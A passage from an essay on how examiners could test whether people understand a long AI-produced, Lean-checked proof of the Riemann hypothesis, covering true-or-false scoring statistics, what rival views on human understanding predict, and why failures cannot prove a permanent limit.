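Examiners could set this examination even for a proof that nobody understands. AI could propose altered statements, and the examiners could keep only those that have been proved or disproved in Lean, so that the answers are known. The errors should be hard to spot from the wording, and some should require readers to connect distant parts of the proof. The reasons in step 4 are harder to mark without an expert. The teach-back avoids this difficulty because the colleague's score shows whether the explanation worked.

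### Scoring the answers

A reader who guesses on 20 true-or-false statements has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, because 21,700 of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally likely patterns of answers have 15 or more correct. A reader who answers "true" every time has the same chance, because the examiners toss a coin to decide whether each statement will be true or false.

If 20 readers all guess, however, there is a 34% chance that at least one will score 15 or more. The examiners should therefore give a second set of 20 statements to anyone who passes. A guesser would pass both sets about once in 2,300 attempts, and the chance that any of 20 guessers would pass both is below 1%.

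The test can also fail people who understand a good deal. A reader who judges 90% of such statements correctly would reach the pass mark of 15 about 99% of the time, but one who judges 70% correctly would reach it only 42% of the time. A longer test separates the 70% reader from a guesser much better. With 60 statements and a pass mark of 39, a guesser has less than a 2% chance of passing, while the 70% reader has more than an 80% chance.

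The examiners should also report separately how often readers accept false statements and how often they reject true ones, because readers with the same total score can make different mistakes. A reader who accepts 9 of 10 true statements and 6 of 10 false ones judges 13 correctly but is too trusting, like the people who approved convincing wrong answers. Another who accepts 6 of the true statements and 3 of the false ones also judges 13 correctly but is too suspicious.

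### What each position predicts

People who think some outputs are beyond human understanding would expect readers who study those outputs to do no better than readers who don't, even with more time, better teaching and a clearer text. They could still expect study to help with the Riemann proof, which may not be one of those outputs.

Deutsch would expect scores to rise as readers get more time and better explanations. If many readers failed after three months, he would expect the reason to be a lack of background, motivation or a good explanation. Examiners could test this by giving the readers who failed another year and a rewritten proof.

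People who think checking is enough need not expect any particular examination scores, but they would expect those who fail to be just as good at using the theorem as those who pass. The examiners could test this by asking both groups to solve problems that rely on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, such as working out how many calculations Miller's test needs for a given number. If readers who understand the proof do no better, that is evidence that checking is enough for this kind of task.

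Some people think an output is unfinished until someone understands it. They would expect readers who pass the exam to be better at other tasks, such as adapting the proof's chain of theta lifts to a new problem or noticing that a different theorem would be more useful. They would also expect a rewritten proof to raise scores, which examiners could test by giving the original 17 million lines to one random group and the readable edition to another. Even if both predictions held, checking could still be enough, since understanding may help with new problems but make no difference to applying the theorem. No exam can show whether understanding is worth having for its own sake.

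### Why failure never proves a permanent limit

Suppose 100 specialists take a version of the test that is too hard to pass by luck, and they all fail. With the usual 95% confidence, the examiners can conclude that fewer than about 3% of similar specialists would pass. But 3% of the roughly 8,000 research mathematicians in American universities would be 240 people, and a single person who understands the proof can start teaching it to the others.

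Testing all 8,000 would not establish a permanent limit either. Such a limit would have to hold for every future reader and every possible explanation, and no finite number of failures can show that. An examiner in 1900 could have tested whether people understood Hadamard's proof of the prime number theorem, but Newman's proof did not appear until 1980.

A success is more conclusive than a failure. If one reader reliably finds the planted errors, predicts the new cases and teaches a colleague to do the same, then at least some people can understand the output. But people might not understand the next output, so successes cannot prove Deutsch's general claim.

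Examiners can get clearer answers to questions that specify the reader, the time and the tools, such as whether a good number theorist can understand the Riemann proof in three months with the AI tools of 2026. If most readers fail, the examiners can change one condition at a time. If readers did better after the proof was rewritten, that would suggest the writing was the obstacle, while if they did better after a course on the Langlands program, that would suggest they lacked background. If neither helped after many serious attempts, there would be stronger evidence than there is now for a limit on human understanding, but not proof.
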